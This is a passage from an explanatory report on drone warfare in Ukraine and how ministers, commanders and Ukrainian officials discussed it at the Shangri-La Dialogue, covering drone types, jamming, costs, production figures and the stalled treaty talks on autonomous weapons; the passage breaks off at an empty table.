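# Drone warfare lessons from Ukraine at the Shangri-La Dialogue

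## What is the Shangri-La Dialogue, and how are drones used in Ukraine?

The Shangri-La Dialogue, formally the Asia Security Summit, is an annual meeting of defence ministers, military chiefs and security officials in Singapore. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a research institute in London, runs it at the Shangri-La Hotel with support from Singapore's government. The first meeting was in 2002. The summit mostly concerns the Asia-Pacific, but since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, speakers have also debated what the war means for Asia, including the cheap uncrewed weapons that both armies now use for much of their fighting.

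### How the Dialogue works

IISS (2024) counted 581 delegates at the 2024 meeting, including 32 government ministers, 25 chiefs of defence and five national security advisers. More than half were officials and officers, from 50 governments and three intergovernmental organisations. Analysts, business people and more than 300 journalists also attended. Singapore's defence ministry announced in *Singapore To Host 23rd Shangri-La Dialogue* (MINDEF, 2026) that 54 delegates of ministerial rank and 44 countries would take part in the 2026 meeting.

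The meeting opens on a Friday evening with a keynote address, usually by a head of state or government. Plenary sessions, open to all delegates, fill most of the weekend. Ministers give prepared speeches and then take questions. IISS reserves the speaking roles for government officials, but journalists and analysts can ask questions from the floor, and the answers sometimes go further than the speeches. In his 2024 keynote, President Ferdinand Marcos Jr of the Philippines referred only indirectly to clashes with China at sea. A *Financial Times* reporter then asked him about the possible killing of a Filipino sailor, and Marcos replied that a death caused by a wilful act would come very close to an act of war.

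Special sessions are smaller roundtables where delegates discuss one subject in more depth, often with military chiefs on the panel. IISS held and livestreamed six in 2024, including one on technological change and the future of warfare. According to *IISS SHANGRI-LA DIALOGUE 23rd Asia Security Summit, Singapore* (Kanehara, 2026), the 2026 programme had three, on strategic stability, coastal security and the resilience of defence industries, all at the same hour on Saturday afternoon. A delegate could attend only one, so a remark about drones in a special session reaches far fewer people in the building than the same remark in a plenary.

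The sidelines are the bilateral meetings, interviews and press conferences held outside the programme. IISS arranged 91 bilateral meetings in 2024 and believes many more took place without its help. Kok and Torode (2026), in *Global tensions set to stalk Singapore's flagship defence summit*, describe carefully worded speeches in public and franker talks behind closed doors. Outsiders learn about the private talks mostly from what participants choose to release.

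The Dialogue adopts no binding decisions. IISS invites governments to outline their defence policies, and a minister speaking there states a national position that commits no other country. Such a speech is good evidence of how a government wants others to see its policy, but weaker evidence of what its forces buy or do.

Arms makers help to pay for the event. The lead sponsors in 2024 included Airbus, BAE Systems, Boeing, Lockheed Martin, RTX and Saab. Palantir, a data-analysis company, and Anduril, an American maker of drones and autonomous weapons, were lower on the list. Some of these companies sell "exquisite" systems, which are highly capable, expensive and produced in small numbers. Anduril also sells "attritable" ones, which are cheap enough for a force to plan on losing many of them. The companies therefore have a financial interest in the debate over the lessons of the war in Ukraine.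 That does not show that any of them shaped the programme, and IISS says it alone decides its activities.

### The drones and their tasks

*Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army's research centre, is the fullest recent account of the drone war. It draws on 38 interviews with Ukrainian and Australian soldiers, officials, engineers and analysts. Molloy cites an assessment that small drones cause about 80 per cent of battlefield casualties, but elsewhere she attributes the majority to artillery. These claims contradict each other, and casualties are hard to attribute to one weapon or the other because drones now find most of the targets that artillery fires at.

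Reconnaissance drones find those targets. Small quadcopters hover over enemy positions and send live video to gunners, who use it to correct their aim. Larger fixed-wing aircraft watch the ground 100 kilometres or more behind the front. Troops who move in large groups under this surveillance soon draw fire, so assault parties have shrunk to between three and ten soldiers, who often advance at night.

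An FPV ("first-person view") drone carries an explosive charge. Its pilot watches the drone's camera feed through goggles and flies it into a vehicle, a trench or a single soldier. Ukrainian forces used up an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025. The aircraft are cheap, but they need sizeable crews. One of Molloy's interviewees lists a driver, a technician, a pilot, a specialist who prepares the warheads and a commander, with separate teams for scouting and for relaying the radio signal. Heavier multirotor drones lift up to 15 kilograms, and crews use them at night to drop bombs, lay mines and carry food and ammunition to positions that trucks cannot reach. On some stretches of the front, ground robots now deliver most supplies.

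Long-range attack drones hit targets far beyond the front. Russia's main type is the Shahed, an Iranian design that Russian factories now build as the Geran. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance (2026), an American advocacy group, puts its range at 1,000 to 2,500 kilometres and notes that the basic model has no camera or seeker. It flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch, so it suits fixed targets such as power stations. Russia sends Shaheds in nightly waves to overload Ukrainian air defences and wear down civilian morale, according to *Drone Saturation*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. Ukraine's own long-range drones hit at least 15 Russian oil refineries between January and May 2026.

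Ukraine increasingly counters Shaheds with interceptors, which are small, fast drones that ram the incoming aircraft or explode beside it. Their pilots depend on radar to find targets in darkness or fog, and without it the success rate drops sharply. The 412th Nemesis Brigade, which flies interceptors and has an interest in the figure, says they now account for one in three Russian air targets destroyed over Ukraine. Russia has kept adapting its Shaheds, adding rear-facing cameras, then air-to-air missiles, and most recently jammers, as Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones to survive Ukraine's cheap interceptors* (2026) describes.

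### Sea drones in the Black Sea

Ukraine has no large warships and built uncrewed boats instead, mainly the Magura and Sea Baby families. At first, remote operators steered boats loaded with explosives into Russian warships, sinking several. In late 2024, Ukraine began launching other weapons from the boats. On 7 December, the Ukrainian navy used them to carry FPV drones to Russian-held oil platforms, where the drones struck surveillance equipment and personnel. On 31 December, a Magura with an air-to-air missile shot down a Russian helicopter near Crimea, and in May 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported that another had shot down a Su-30 fighter. In December 2025, Ukraine's security service announced that an underwater drone had damaged a submarine in the port of Novorossiysk, though the extent of the damage remains uncertain.

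*Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French Institute of International Relations, concludes that this campaign pushed back a far stronger navy and secured Ukraine's export corridors at sea, but did not give Ukraine command of the Black Sea. The boats were not solely responsible, since Ukraine also used cruise missiles against the fleet and benefited from surprise. One of Molloy's interviewees notes that a moving boat leaves a wake and stands out in infrared against the water, and doubts that the same tactics would work on a navy that expected them. This objection is relevant to any plan to copy the method in Asia.

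### From jamming to autonomy

An ordinary FPV drone depends on a radio link that carries the pilot's commands to the drone and the camera picture back. Many drones also use satellite signals to find their position. Electronic warfare attacks both kinds of signal. A jammer floods the frequency with noise until the pilot loses the picture or the controls, while a "spoofing" transmitter sends the drone false coordinates.

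Pilots first responded to jamming by changing frequency. In 2023 most FPV drones used two bands, near 868 and 915 megahertz, but by 2025 they were spread across roughly 300 to 1,200 megahertz. Covering that range takes many more jammers, and stronger ones. Molloy reports that a 20-watt module could be enough in 2022 and 2023, but that by 2026 anything under about 50 watts per channel was often not worth using.

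Fibre-optic cable replaces the drone's radio link. As it flies, the drone unwinds a spool of hair-thin glass fibre, which carries both video and commands. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in military radio, documented the first Russian examples in March 2024, and Ukrainian units followed within about a week. Jamming has no effect on the cable, and the drone gives off no control signal for a detector to pick up. It can also fly down stairwells and into basements where a radio drone would lose contact. By January 2026 the usual range was 15 to 25 kilometres. But the heavy spool leaves less room for explosives, and the fibre catches on trees. In the wooded parts of Russia's Kursk region, pilots had to fly so slowly that Ukrainian soldiers could shoot the drones down with shotguns. The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, lists barriers, radar tripwires and acoustic sensors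 among the other defences but considers none of them a complete solution.

Radio-controlled drones remain in wide use, and Molloy still describes jamming as the most effective way to stop a drone in flight. Kostiuk and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they say the jamming race has been obsolete since cable-guided drones arrived.

Another way to deal with a broken link is terminal guidance. The pilot flies the drone close to the target and marks it in the camera picture. Image-recognition software then tracks the target and steers the last part of the flight, so the drone can still hit if a jammer cuts the connection after that point.

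Sources disagree about how well terminal guidance works. According to the newsletter Trench Art, it reached FPV drones on a large scale in 2025 and medium-range attack drones in 2026, and has largely solved the jamming problem. Molloy calls the same technology immature and unreliable at scale, and one of her interviewees says his side's system holds its course only if the target stays still. The sources may disagree partly because they are measuring different things, since an army can issue many guidance kits before the kits become reliable. So far, the evidence that the software is spreading is stronger than the evidence that it has overcome jamming.

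Autonomy is the share of a weapon's tasks that software performs, and a weapon can be highly autonomous without choosing its target. A basic Shahed drone may fly for hours without a pilot, but a person picked its destination and it has no sensor for picking another. With terminal guidance, the pilot selects a vehicle and software flies the drone the last stretch towards it. Software does choose the target when it searches an area, classifies the objects in the camera image and selects one to strike.

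Real operations combine these functions. On 1 June 2025, the last day of that year's Dialogue, Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb attacked bomber bases deep inside Russia with FPV drones hidden in trucks. People controlled the drones through Russian mobile-phone networks, an autopilot kept them steady despite signal delays, and AI software helped aim them at the parked aircraft.

Kostiuk and colleagues find that human operators in Ukraine still decide whether to kill, and that AI mainly speeds up navigation, tracking and data sorting. But Molloy reports that both sides have begun to field small numbers of drones that can identify a target, such as a vehicle, and home in on it without further input. With these drones, a person chooses the target only if the crew must confirm it first. That can depend on settings and orders that people outside the unit cannot see, which is one reason governments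 struggle to agree on limits for autonomous weapons.

### Attrition and the price of a shot

Attrition means wearing an enemy down through losses of people and equipment. In a war of attrition, the price of a weapon and the speed at which factories can replace it both matter.

Molloy puts the price of a Russian-built Shahed-type drone at $35,000 to $45,000. Livingstone (2026) reports in *NATO nations size up an interceptor-drone bazaar where low price is everything* that a Patriot missile, the American interceptor that can stop such a drone, costs more than $3 million. At $40,000 per drone, the defender spends at least $75 for every dollar the attacker spends. American forces typically fire at least two missiles at each target, according to Oman Observer's *How Iran's low-tech drones have cost the US*, which doubles the ratio. Interceptor drones reverse the imbalance because they cost less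 than the drones they destroy.

| What the defender fires | Cost | Compared with a $40,000 drone |
|---|---|---|
| Two Patriot missiles | over $6 million | at least 150 times as much |
| One Patriot missile | over $3 million | at least 75 times as much |
| One Merops, an American interceptor drone | $15,000 | about three-eighths |
| One Ukrainian interceptor drone | $1,000 to $5,000 | one-fortieth to one-eighth |

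Ukraine moved down this table over several years, adding machine-gun teams and interceptor drones to save its missiles. The United States made the same shift hurriedly. After using hundreds of Patriot missiles against Iranian Shahed drones in early 2026, the US Army bought 13,000 Merops interceptors in eight days.

The $40,000 price also understates what Russia spends for each Shahed that gets through, because most never arrive. Ukraine stopped 92 per cent of them in May 2026. At that rate, 100 drones cost Russia $4 million and eight get through, or $500,000 for each arrival. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* uses earlier data and gives a lower figure of about $350,000 per target struck, against roughly $1 million for the most economical Russian missile. Drones are still cheaper than missiles per target struck, but by a much narrower margin than their price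 suggests.

*The Indispensable Interceptor*, published by the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, argues that a Patriot battery earns its cost by keeping enemy bombers away, and that price comparisons cannot count the attacks it prevents. This is a good reason to own Patriots but a poor one to fire them at Shaheds, because the supply of interceptors is so small. Lockheed Martin built about 600 of the current PAC-3 interceptors in 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *$20K Drones Vs. $4M Patriot Missiles*. At two missiles per drone, that year's production would have dealt with about 300 of the 999 drones Russia launched in a single attack on 24 March 2026.

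## What did Zelensky and other Ukrainian officials tell the Dialogue about drones?

Ukrainian officials said little in public about drones at the Dialogue before 2025. President Volodymyr Zelensky spoke there twice, by video in 2022 and in person in 2024, and both times he mainly wanted diplomatic support from Asian governments. In 2025 a deputy defence minister, Oleksandr Kozenko, gave a talk largely about drones and Ukraine's capacity to build them.

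### Missiles, ports and tanks in 2022 and 2023

Zelensky did not mention drones when he addressed the 2022 meeting from Kyiv on 11 June, less than four months into the full-scale war. He did give a figure for cruise missiles, saying that Russia had used 2,595 of them against Ukraine in 108 days, according to the published text, *On the battlefield in Ukraine* (2022). He spent more time on the Black Sea, where the Russian fleet had closed Ukraine's ports. He warned that if the blockade continued, food shortages in Asia and Africa would bring political chaos and could topple governments. He asked his listeners for sanctions and for limits on servicing Russian ships in their ports. He also quoted Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, on what happens to small countries without international law.

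When asked what Taiwan could do under military and political pressure from China, Zelensky argued that other countries must not leave a weaker one at the mercy of a richer, larger and better-equipped neighbour. His answer, as quoted in Military Times' *Ukrainian president calls for preemptive diplomacy at Shangri-La security forum* (2022), did not address how a small force can hold off a large one, with drones or by other means.

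In June 2023 Oleksii Reznikov became the first Ukrainian defence minister to attend the Dialogue in Singapore, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's Defense Minister visits Asian Security summit Shangri-La Dialogue* (2023). His reported discussions took place in bilateral meetings. Ukrinform's *Ukraine's Reznikov meets with U.S., Canadian defense ministers* says that he and the Canadian minister discussed the front lines, the training of Ukrainian soldiers and Ukraine's upcoming counter-offensive, and that he welcomed Canada's decision to join a group of countries supplying tanks. Cambodia, which has long experience of clearing landmines, offered to help with demining, according to Ukrinform's *Reznikov meets with Cambodian defense minister in Singapore* (2023). He also met the ministers of Singapore, Australia and New Zealand. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's defence minister visits Singapore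 for security forum* (2023) reports that he summed up the common ground in all his meetings as the rule of law prevailing over the rule of force.

These reported topics do not include drones. But the reports are based largely on Reznikov's short social-media posts, which would not list everything discussed, so he may have raised drones in private.

### The speech of 2 June 2024

Zelensky made a surprise visit in 2024, arriving on Saturday 1 June and speaking the next morning in the last plenary, alongside the defence ministers of Malaysia and Singapore. His speech was about a peace summit that Switzerland would host on 15 and 16 June. He said more than 100 countries and international organisations had agreed to attend, and he wanted Asian leaders to join them. The agenda was nuclear security, food security, and the release of prisoners of war and of Ukrainian children whom Russia had abducted.

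Zelensky said little about drones. *Speech by Volodymyr Zelenskyy at the Plenary Session* (2024), the text his office published, uses the word "drones" twice. He first used it when listing what Ukraine was doing with its partners, which included obtaining air defences and working to "co-produce weaponry and drones". He used it again when describing Russian strikes of nearly a hundred missiles and drones in a single day. He cited that attack when he thanked the United States, Germany and the Netherlands for air defence systems, and singled out the Patriot. He did not discuss how Ukraine's own drones worked, what they cost or how its army used them.

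One other passage touches on drones without mentioning them. Zelensky said that after Russia left an agreement that had let Ukrainian grain ships through, exports resumed "thanks to our soldiers who defeated Russia at sea", and 50 million tons of cargo had since passed through Ukraine's own corridor. Sea drones played a large part in that defeat. Zelensky could easily have explained their role to the many naval officers in the audience, but he went straight on to credit diplomacy as well.

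This restraint was probably tactical. Several of the governments he was courting avoid taking sides in the war, and he stressed to them that the summit had nothing to do with supplying weapons, according to The Nation Thailand's *Zelensky seeks Asia's support for Ukraine's peace plan* (2024). A speech about Ukrainian weapons would have made that assurance harder to believe.

Zelensky does not appear to have discussed drones when taking questions either. The IISS summary describes three questions from delegates. A Cambodian adviser asked whether Ukraine and its allies should call on Israel to respect humanitarian law. Sir John Chipman, the institute's executive chairman, asked whether the Swiss summit would discuss the seizure of Russian state assets. Veerle Nouwens, who runs its Asian office, asked what Zelensky hoped for from Asia-Pacific countries. The summary may have left out a passing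 remark about drones, but it probably would have included a substantial exchange.

Ukraine's military needs came up mostly outside the plenary, where the main topic was air defence. Zelensky said he had discussed it that morning with the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, along with F-16 fighters and a bilateral security agreement. Reuters' *At Shangri-La Dialogue, Ukraine's allies, Zelensky push for more defence aid* (2024) reports that General Carsten Breuer, Germany's chief of defence, also named surface-to-air missiles as Ukraine's top need. Local commentary treated the visit as diplomacy too. Chong (2024), a scholar at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, thought the visit was significant because it drew attention to multilateralism.

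On the sidelines of the same meeting, Ukraine's new defence minister, Rustem Umerov, met his Singaporean counterpart, Ng Eng Hen. Umerov thanked him for 22 ambulances, briefed him on the front line and said he looked forward to cooperation, "in particular in the field of defense technologies". Ukrinform's *Ukraine, Singapore defense chiefs talk developing defense tech ties* takes all this from Umerov's Facebook post. The post does not mention drones or any other specific technology, and it records no commitment from Singapore.

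### China and dual-use goods

Zelensky was much blunter at his press conference than he had been on the platform. He accused Russia of using Chinese diplomats to keep countries away from the Swiss summit, and called China "an instrument in the hands of" Vladimir Putin. That remark led much of the coverage, including Breaking Defense's *In surprise Singapore visit, Zelenskyy accuses China of disrupting peace talks* (2024). Citing intelligence reports, Zelensky also said that China was providing equipment that Russia had used in the war, contrary to a promise he said President Xi Jinping had made to him. He added that Chinese support would make the war last longer.

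Ukrainian officials evidently thought the remarks would be unhelpful in an official record. The account from the president's office, *President at the Press Conference in Singapore* (2024), is about the peace summit and omits the accusation. It mentions only that Ukraine had invited China to attend.

The charge matters for drones because many of their parts are "dual-use", meaning they have both civilian and military uses. The motors, cameras and batteries in a hobbyist's quadcopter also work in an FPV drone. But The Nation Thailand's report, which comes from Singapore's *Straits Times*, does not specify what the "equipment" was. The term could cover drone components, machine tools, missile electronics or all of these, so the remark is poor evidence that Zelensky used the Dialogue to complain about Chinese drone parts.

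China's defence minister, Admiral Dong Jun, also spoke about dual-use goods that day. He said that China had never provided weapons to either side and had "put strict controls on exports of dual-use items", as quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Zelensky meets heads of state in Singapore*. Dong's session began at 08:35, almost three hours before Zelensky's, and Zelensky met the press only after his own speech, so Dong was not replying to him. Austin sat in the front row for Zelensky's speech, but Dong did not appear to be in the room, according to the Associated Press' *Zelenskyy urges top defense officials to attend upcoming summit*. Zelensky said he had hoped to meet the Chinese delegation but had not managed to.

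Dong denied that China supplied weapons, whereas Zelensky spoke of equipment, so their statements do not directly contradict each other. A government can also strictly control exports of motors or circuit boards while some still reach Russian factories through traders or third countries. Neither man offered evidence in Singapore that would establish how much reached Russia.

### Kozenko's offer in 2025

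Kozenko, a deputy minister, appeared a year later. He could attract much less attention from the world's press than a wartime president, but he sat on a panel about defence innovation with people who buy and use weapons. They included Breuer and Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, as well as India's chief of defence staff and the head of Brazil's joint staff.

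Kozenko told them that Ukraine's industry could build 10 million drones a year, of several types, for use in the air, on land and at sea. He said they cost far less than comparable foreign products and had been proven in combat. He also said that drones made up 80 per cent of all battlefield strikes, and that what pilots learned each day was changing the army's doctrine, its formal guidance on how to fight. He invited foreign defence companies to fund production in Ukraine, set up joint ventures and share expertise. All of this comes from *The Ukrainian defense industry has the capability to produce 10 million drones*, published by his own ministry, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine. It reads as much like a sales pitch as a briefing, and it gives no prices to support the claim about cost.

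The 10 million figure is the easiest to misread because it describes capacity, the number of drones Ukraine's factories could build in a year if they had enough orders, money, parts and workers. Kozenko's request for foreign funding suggests that money, at least, was short. A year later, a senior Ukrainian defence official said that four million drones a year was nowhere near enough and that Ukraine could reach 20 million if its allies helped, according to *Ukrainian Military Calls on NATO Allies to Help Build Record 20 Million Drones* (Korshak, 2026). If four million was the real rate in 2026, the factories were building two-fifths of what Kozenko had said they could make in 2025, and quoting his figure as actual production would more than double the likely number.

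The ministry's 80 per cent figure is a share of strikes, so it differs from the estimate that small drones cause about 80 per cent of casualties. A weapon could easily account for most strikes but a smaller share of casualties, because pilots may send several drones at one vehicle before one gets through, and a single artillery shell can wound several people. The ministry does not explain how it counts a strike.

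Kozenko's private meetings were less about drones than his talk was. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Defense industry development, Capability Coalition efforts, and assistance to Ukraine* lists meetings with two ministers from the region, Gilberto Teodoro of the Philippines and Judith Collins of New Zealand, as well as senior defence officials from Singapore, Australia and Poland and representatives of large arms companies. He again proposed joint ventures and argued that Ukraine's experience of expanding production quickly would be valuable to foreign firms. He also asked for air defence systems and missiles for them. He praised Australia's Bushmaster armoured vehicle to the Australians and told them Ukraine needed more, and he discussed aviation and heavy armour with the Poles.

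Ukraine was promoting cheap drones to Asian militaries while asking the same governments for the expensive conventional equipment on this list, which drones had not replaced. Kozenko connected the two by telling his hosts that the battlefield was the best testing ground, so a country that gave Ukraine weapons would learn how well they worked.

The ministry reports that its partners promised support and closer cooperation, but it mentions no contracts. The Philippine side described the Teodoro meeting in similarly general terms, as a discussion of deeper defence cooperation, according to The Gaze's *Philippines Eyes Strategic Defense Cooperation with Ukraine at Shangri-La Dialogue*, which follows up a *Manila Times* report. The Philippines later pursued the contact further.

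### The raid of 1 June 2025

On the evening of Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's raid on Russian bomber bases, Zelensky said that the operation had used 117 drones and had damaged or destroyed more than 40 aircraft, 34 per cent of those that carry Russia's strategic cruise missiles. These were early figures from a government at war. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, judged that Russia would struggle to replace the lost aircraft and might have to spread its air defences over a much wider area.

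At his press conference at the 2024 Dialogue in Singapore, Zelensky complained that Ukraine had neither the systems nor the permission to hit the airfields from which Russia was constantly attacking it. By his own account, he had approved the drone raid a year and a half before it happened, so planning had already been under way for about six months by then. He may have had other airfields in mind, but the drones gave Ukraine a way to reach distant bases without waiting for an ally's missiles or consent.

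The raid came too late to influence anything said on the first two days of the 2025 meeting, including the Saturday speech by the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. The next day, the Washington Examiner's *In Singapore, Hegseth threatens 'devastating consequences' if China attempts to conquer Taiwan* covered the raid and the speech as separate stories in one newsletter, without connecting them. If the raid changed any delegates' minds, it did so in the meeting's closing hours on Sunday or after they had flown home.

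### Ukraine's place in the 2026 meeting

It is unclear who represented Ukraine in 2026, or whether it sent a senior official. *No more 'freeloading', China's delegation, war in an AI age* (2026), an article by the Singaporean news site Mothership, names no Ukrainian speaker. Mothership's staff had watched the keynote, six plenaries and two of the three special sessions, so they would probably have noticed a prominent Ukrainian speech. But the article covers only selected themes, and it would not have mentioned an official who came only for private meetings.

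On the sidelines, US Defense Secretary Hegseth told reporters that the United States had learned a great deal from how quickly Ukraine increased its drone numbers and from its ability to adapt the technology week by week, according to Bulin, in *The US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the US is training in Ukraine*. The reporters also asked him about another request from Zelensky for air defence.

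## What did ministers and commanders say about mass production and human control?

Military chiefs at the Dialogue discussed human control mainly in two special sessions, one in 2024 on AI and future warfare and one in 2026 on strategic stability. Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, said most about mass-produced drones at a press conference in 2026, a few hours after a speech that left them out. The head of the Red Cross asked at the 2024 session for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. By late November 2026, governments had not agreed to negotiate one.

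### The 2024 session on AI and future warfare

IISS held the session on 1 June 2024, the day before Zelensky's speech. The speakers were General Timothy Haugh, head of US Cyber Command; Lieutenant General Ahsan Gulrez of Pakistan's joint staff; Admiral Rob Bauer, chair of NATO's Military Committee; and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war.

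Bauer drew most directly on Ukraine. He said war still involved trenches, artillery and human soldiers, though some people might imagine it now consisted of drones, AI and quantum technology. His description fitted a front where drones were often used to find targets for artillery. He also urged countries to cooperate on systems that let commanders see more of the battlefield, citing Ukraine's successes.

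According to NATO, he said that every advance in military technology had increased the power to destroy, but "our ability to regulate is rapidly decreasing". He asked whether rival blocs with different rules could coexist. Neither NATO's account nor the IISS summary records a specific rule he wanted.

Haugh relied on voluntary commitments and praised the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, an American initiative that 55 countries had endorsed. The declaration is not legally binding. Haugh contrasted the American approach with that of countries that use AI to control their societies, and said that governments adopting new technologies should think about the values behind them. This argument is unlikely to reassure a government that does not already trust the United States.

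Gulrez said powerful tools were reaching smaller states, armed groups and technology companies, and that countries were using them in the "grey zone" between peace and war, for example in cyberattacks and propaganda. Armies were changing their doctrine to keep up, which raised the question of what role people should have in operating autonomous weapons. He asked for an international framework covering regulation, transparency and accessibility. Accessibility probably mattered to Pakistan because rules that only restricted AI could preserve richer countries' lead.

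Spoljaric made the most specific proposal. In *Speech given by Mirjana Spoljaric* (2024), she called for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects, and strictly limit all others. She and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted governments to conclude it by 2026. She treated AI that helps commanders choose targets as a separate problem and asked that human judgment remain central to those decisions.

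The IISS summary makes her sound more alarmed about the present than she was. According to the summary, she described the "increasingly widespread use" of autonomous weapons without human intervention. In her own text, she said trends pointed to their future use against more kinds of target, for longer periods and with fewer chances for a person to step in.

Applied to Ukraine, her proposal would ban drones whose software searches for soldiers and attacks them. Drones that search for vehicles could remain legal within strict limits, even though vehicles usually have people inside. Terminal guidance would be the easiest to defend, as long as the software reliably stayed on the target the pilot chose.

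Spoljaric acknowledged that armed forces want more autonomy because autonomous weapons can attack where communications fail, and she gave the seas of the Asia-Pacific as an example. Jamming has also pushed both armies in Ukraine toward autonomy. A rule requiring that a person be able to stop every attack would therefore hamper an army most where jamming is heaviest.

### The treaty effort in late 2026

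The main talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified and that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. They met in Geneva in November 2026 for a review conference. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that members begin negotiating rules on autonomous weapons.

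Midway through the week, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the conference ended on 21 November with an agreement only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", though she conceded that others might take a more negative view.

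Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal's wording weakened. By Thursday evening, delegates had put its main parts in square brackets, marking them as disputed. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still called for them to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

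The change left open whether the result would be binding. Løvold writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and he bases parts of his account on what delegates told him in the corridors. Still, ABC News also reports that activists blamed Russia and the United States, and that both countries wanted fewer limits on developing these weapons.

Spoljaric had asked governments to finish a treaty by 2026, but they had not even agreed to start negotiating one. ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. Three days after the conference, Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*, argued for limits at the UN Security Council, saying that no weapon or technology should put the fighting beyond human control.

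### Faster decisions: the 2026 session

The 2026 special session on strategic stability was held on 30 May. The term usually refers to the risk of nuclear war, but the panel spent most of its time on AI, according to The Next Web's *AI eclipsed nuclear weapons as the dominant threat*. Lieutenant General Nauman Zakria, who commands Pakistan's rocket force, said AI shortens what officers call the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide and act) until a person "can't evaluate the situation fast enough". He said people then act irrationally and go to extremes.

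Major General Meng Xiangqing of China's National Defence University said that the United States and Israel had used AI to select more than a thousand targets in the first days of the war in Iran, Mothership reports. He said this could make armed forces more effective but could also take a war in an uncontrolled direction. Meng had an obvious interest in criticising American methods, but the Pentagon has confirmed that its forces used "advanced AI tools" to sort data and speed up targeting in that campaign. China's own position is ambiguous. It has called for international rules on military AI while investing heavily in it, and does not mention limits on lethal autonomous weapons in its position paper on the subject.

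General Onno Eichelsheim, the Dutch chief of defence, agreed that AI brought a huge risk of escalation but expected armed forces to use it anyway, as some already did. The Next Web then gives the example of Ukraine, where forces use AI to anticipate Russian attacks, coordinate drones and identify targets. It is unclear whether the example was his or the outlet's.

These speakers worried mostly about people approving attacks too quickly, a different problem from drones choosing their own targets. An officer who accepts a long list of targets from a computer has made a decision, but may not have had time to understand it. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not cover that practice. Spoljaric, who was also on this panel, said, "We don't know where the trigger is pulled." The person responsible might be thousands of kilometres away, which makes it harder for aid workers to find someone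 who can protect civilians or their own staff.

Nushirwan bin Zainal Abidin of Malaysia's National Security Council said it was logical for countries to agree on common standards for AI, as they eventually had for telecommunications, but he did not expect them to do so soon.

### Hegseth on 30 May 2026

Hegseth had addressed the first plenary that morning without mentioning Ukraine, drones or AI, although AI came up in almost every other session. He focused on allies' spending, asking them for 3.5 per cent of GDP, and told the hall that the region needed combat power instead of conferences: "less Shangri-La, more ships, more subs" (Hegseth, 2026, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at the 2026 Shangri-La Dialogue*).

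The slogan was about spending, and he may not have meant it as a view on drones. Still, it fits poorly with the lessons of the war in Ukraine, because ships and submarines are among the most expensive and slowest weapons to build, and Ukraine pushed back a fleet without large warships of its own. He also promised that American factories would produce weapons "at scale, at speed, and at a reasonable price", which could apply to drones as well as missiles. A Singaporean commentary, RSIS (2026), objected to the other half of the slogan, arguing that security conferences help reduce risks and form shared norms.

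Hegseth said more at the US Embassy later that day. A reporter said that the United States expected to make about 300,000 drones by 2027, while Ukraine was making an estimated 10,000 to 20,000 a day, and asked what the Americans were learning. Hegseth replied that the 2027 budget would put $56 billion into "drone dominance", according to the U.S. Department of War's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth Holds a Press Availability*. He said that what mattered was being able to produce drones quickly and in quantity while adapting them "week after week".

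He then qualified this by saying that the United States needed both kinds of weapon. It would keep exquisite systems that could do "what only America can do on autonomy" and add what the official transcript calls an "attributable component". "Attributable" means traceable to whoever is responsible, which makes no sense here, so he apparently said "attritable".

Hegseth did not break down the $56 billion or say how many drones it would buy. Divided among 300,000 aircraft, it would come to about $187,000 each, more than four times the price of a Shahed, so the total must include larger systems, research or other costs besides drones like Ukraine's.

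The reporter also asked whether Ukraine would get more Patriot missiles. Hegseth made no specific promise, but in answer to a later question he described a plan to increase missile production. The Pentagon would give companies orders for the next five to seven years so that they could safely invest in new factories, and output would rise by thousands of missiles a year. Such contracts suit a missile whose design changes slowly. A seven-year order for a small drone could leave the army with a model that enemy jammers had defeated within months, so the army needs a different way to buy drones that must be adapted weekly.

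Another reporter asked about limits on AI. Hegseth said talks with China about "guardrails" had been productive and would continue, but that it was also his department's job "to run the fastest". He recognised that the two aims were in tension and did not say which limits he would accept.

### Comparing American and Ukrainian production

Ukraine would make 300,000 drones in 15 days at a rate of 20,000 a day, or in 30 days at 10,000 a day. The reporter's range equals 3.65 million to 7.3 million drones a year.

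Other estimates for 2026 fall within that range. Air Chief Marshal Johnny Stringer, a deputy commander at NATO, expected Ukraine to build five million drones during the year (Novelly, 2026, *Ukraine will build 5M drones in 2026. NATO must learn how*). That is about 13,700 a day. The four million a year that a senior Ukrainian official called inadequate is about 11,000 a day. Kozenko's figure of 10 million for 2025 is higher because it was a claim about capacity.

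| Figure for Ukraine | What it describes | Drones a year | Time to make 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
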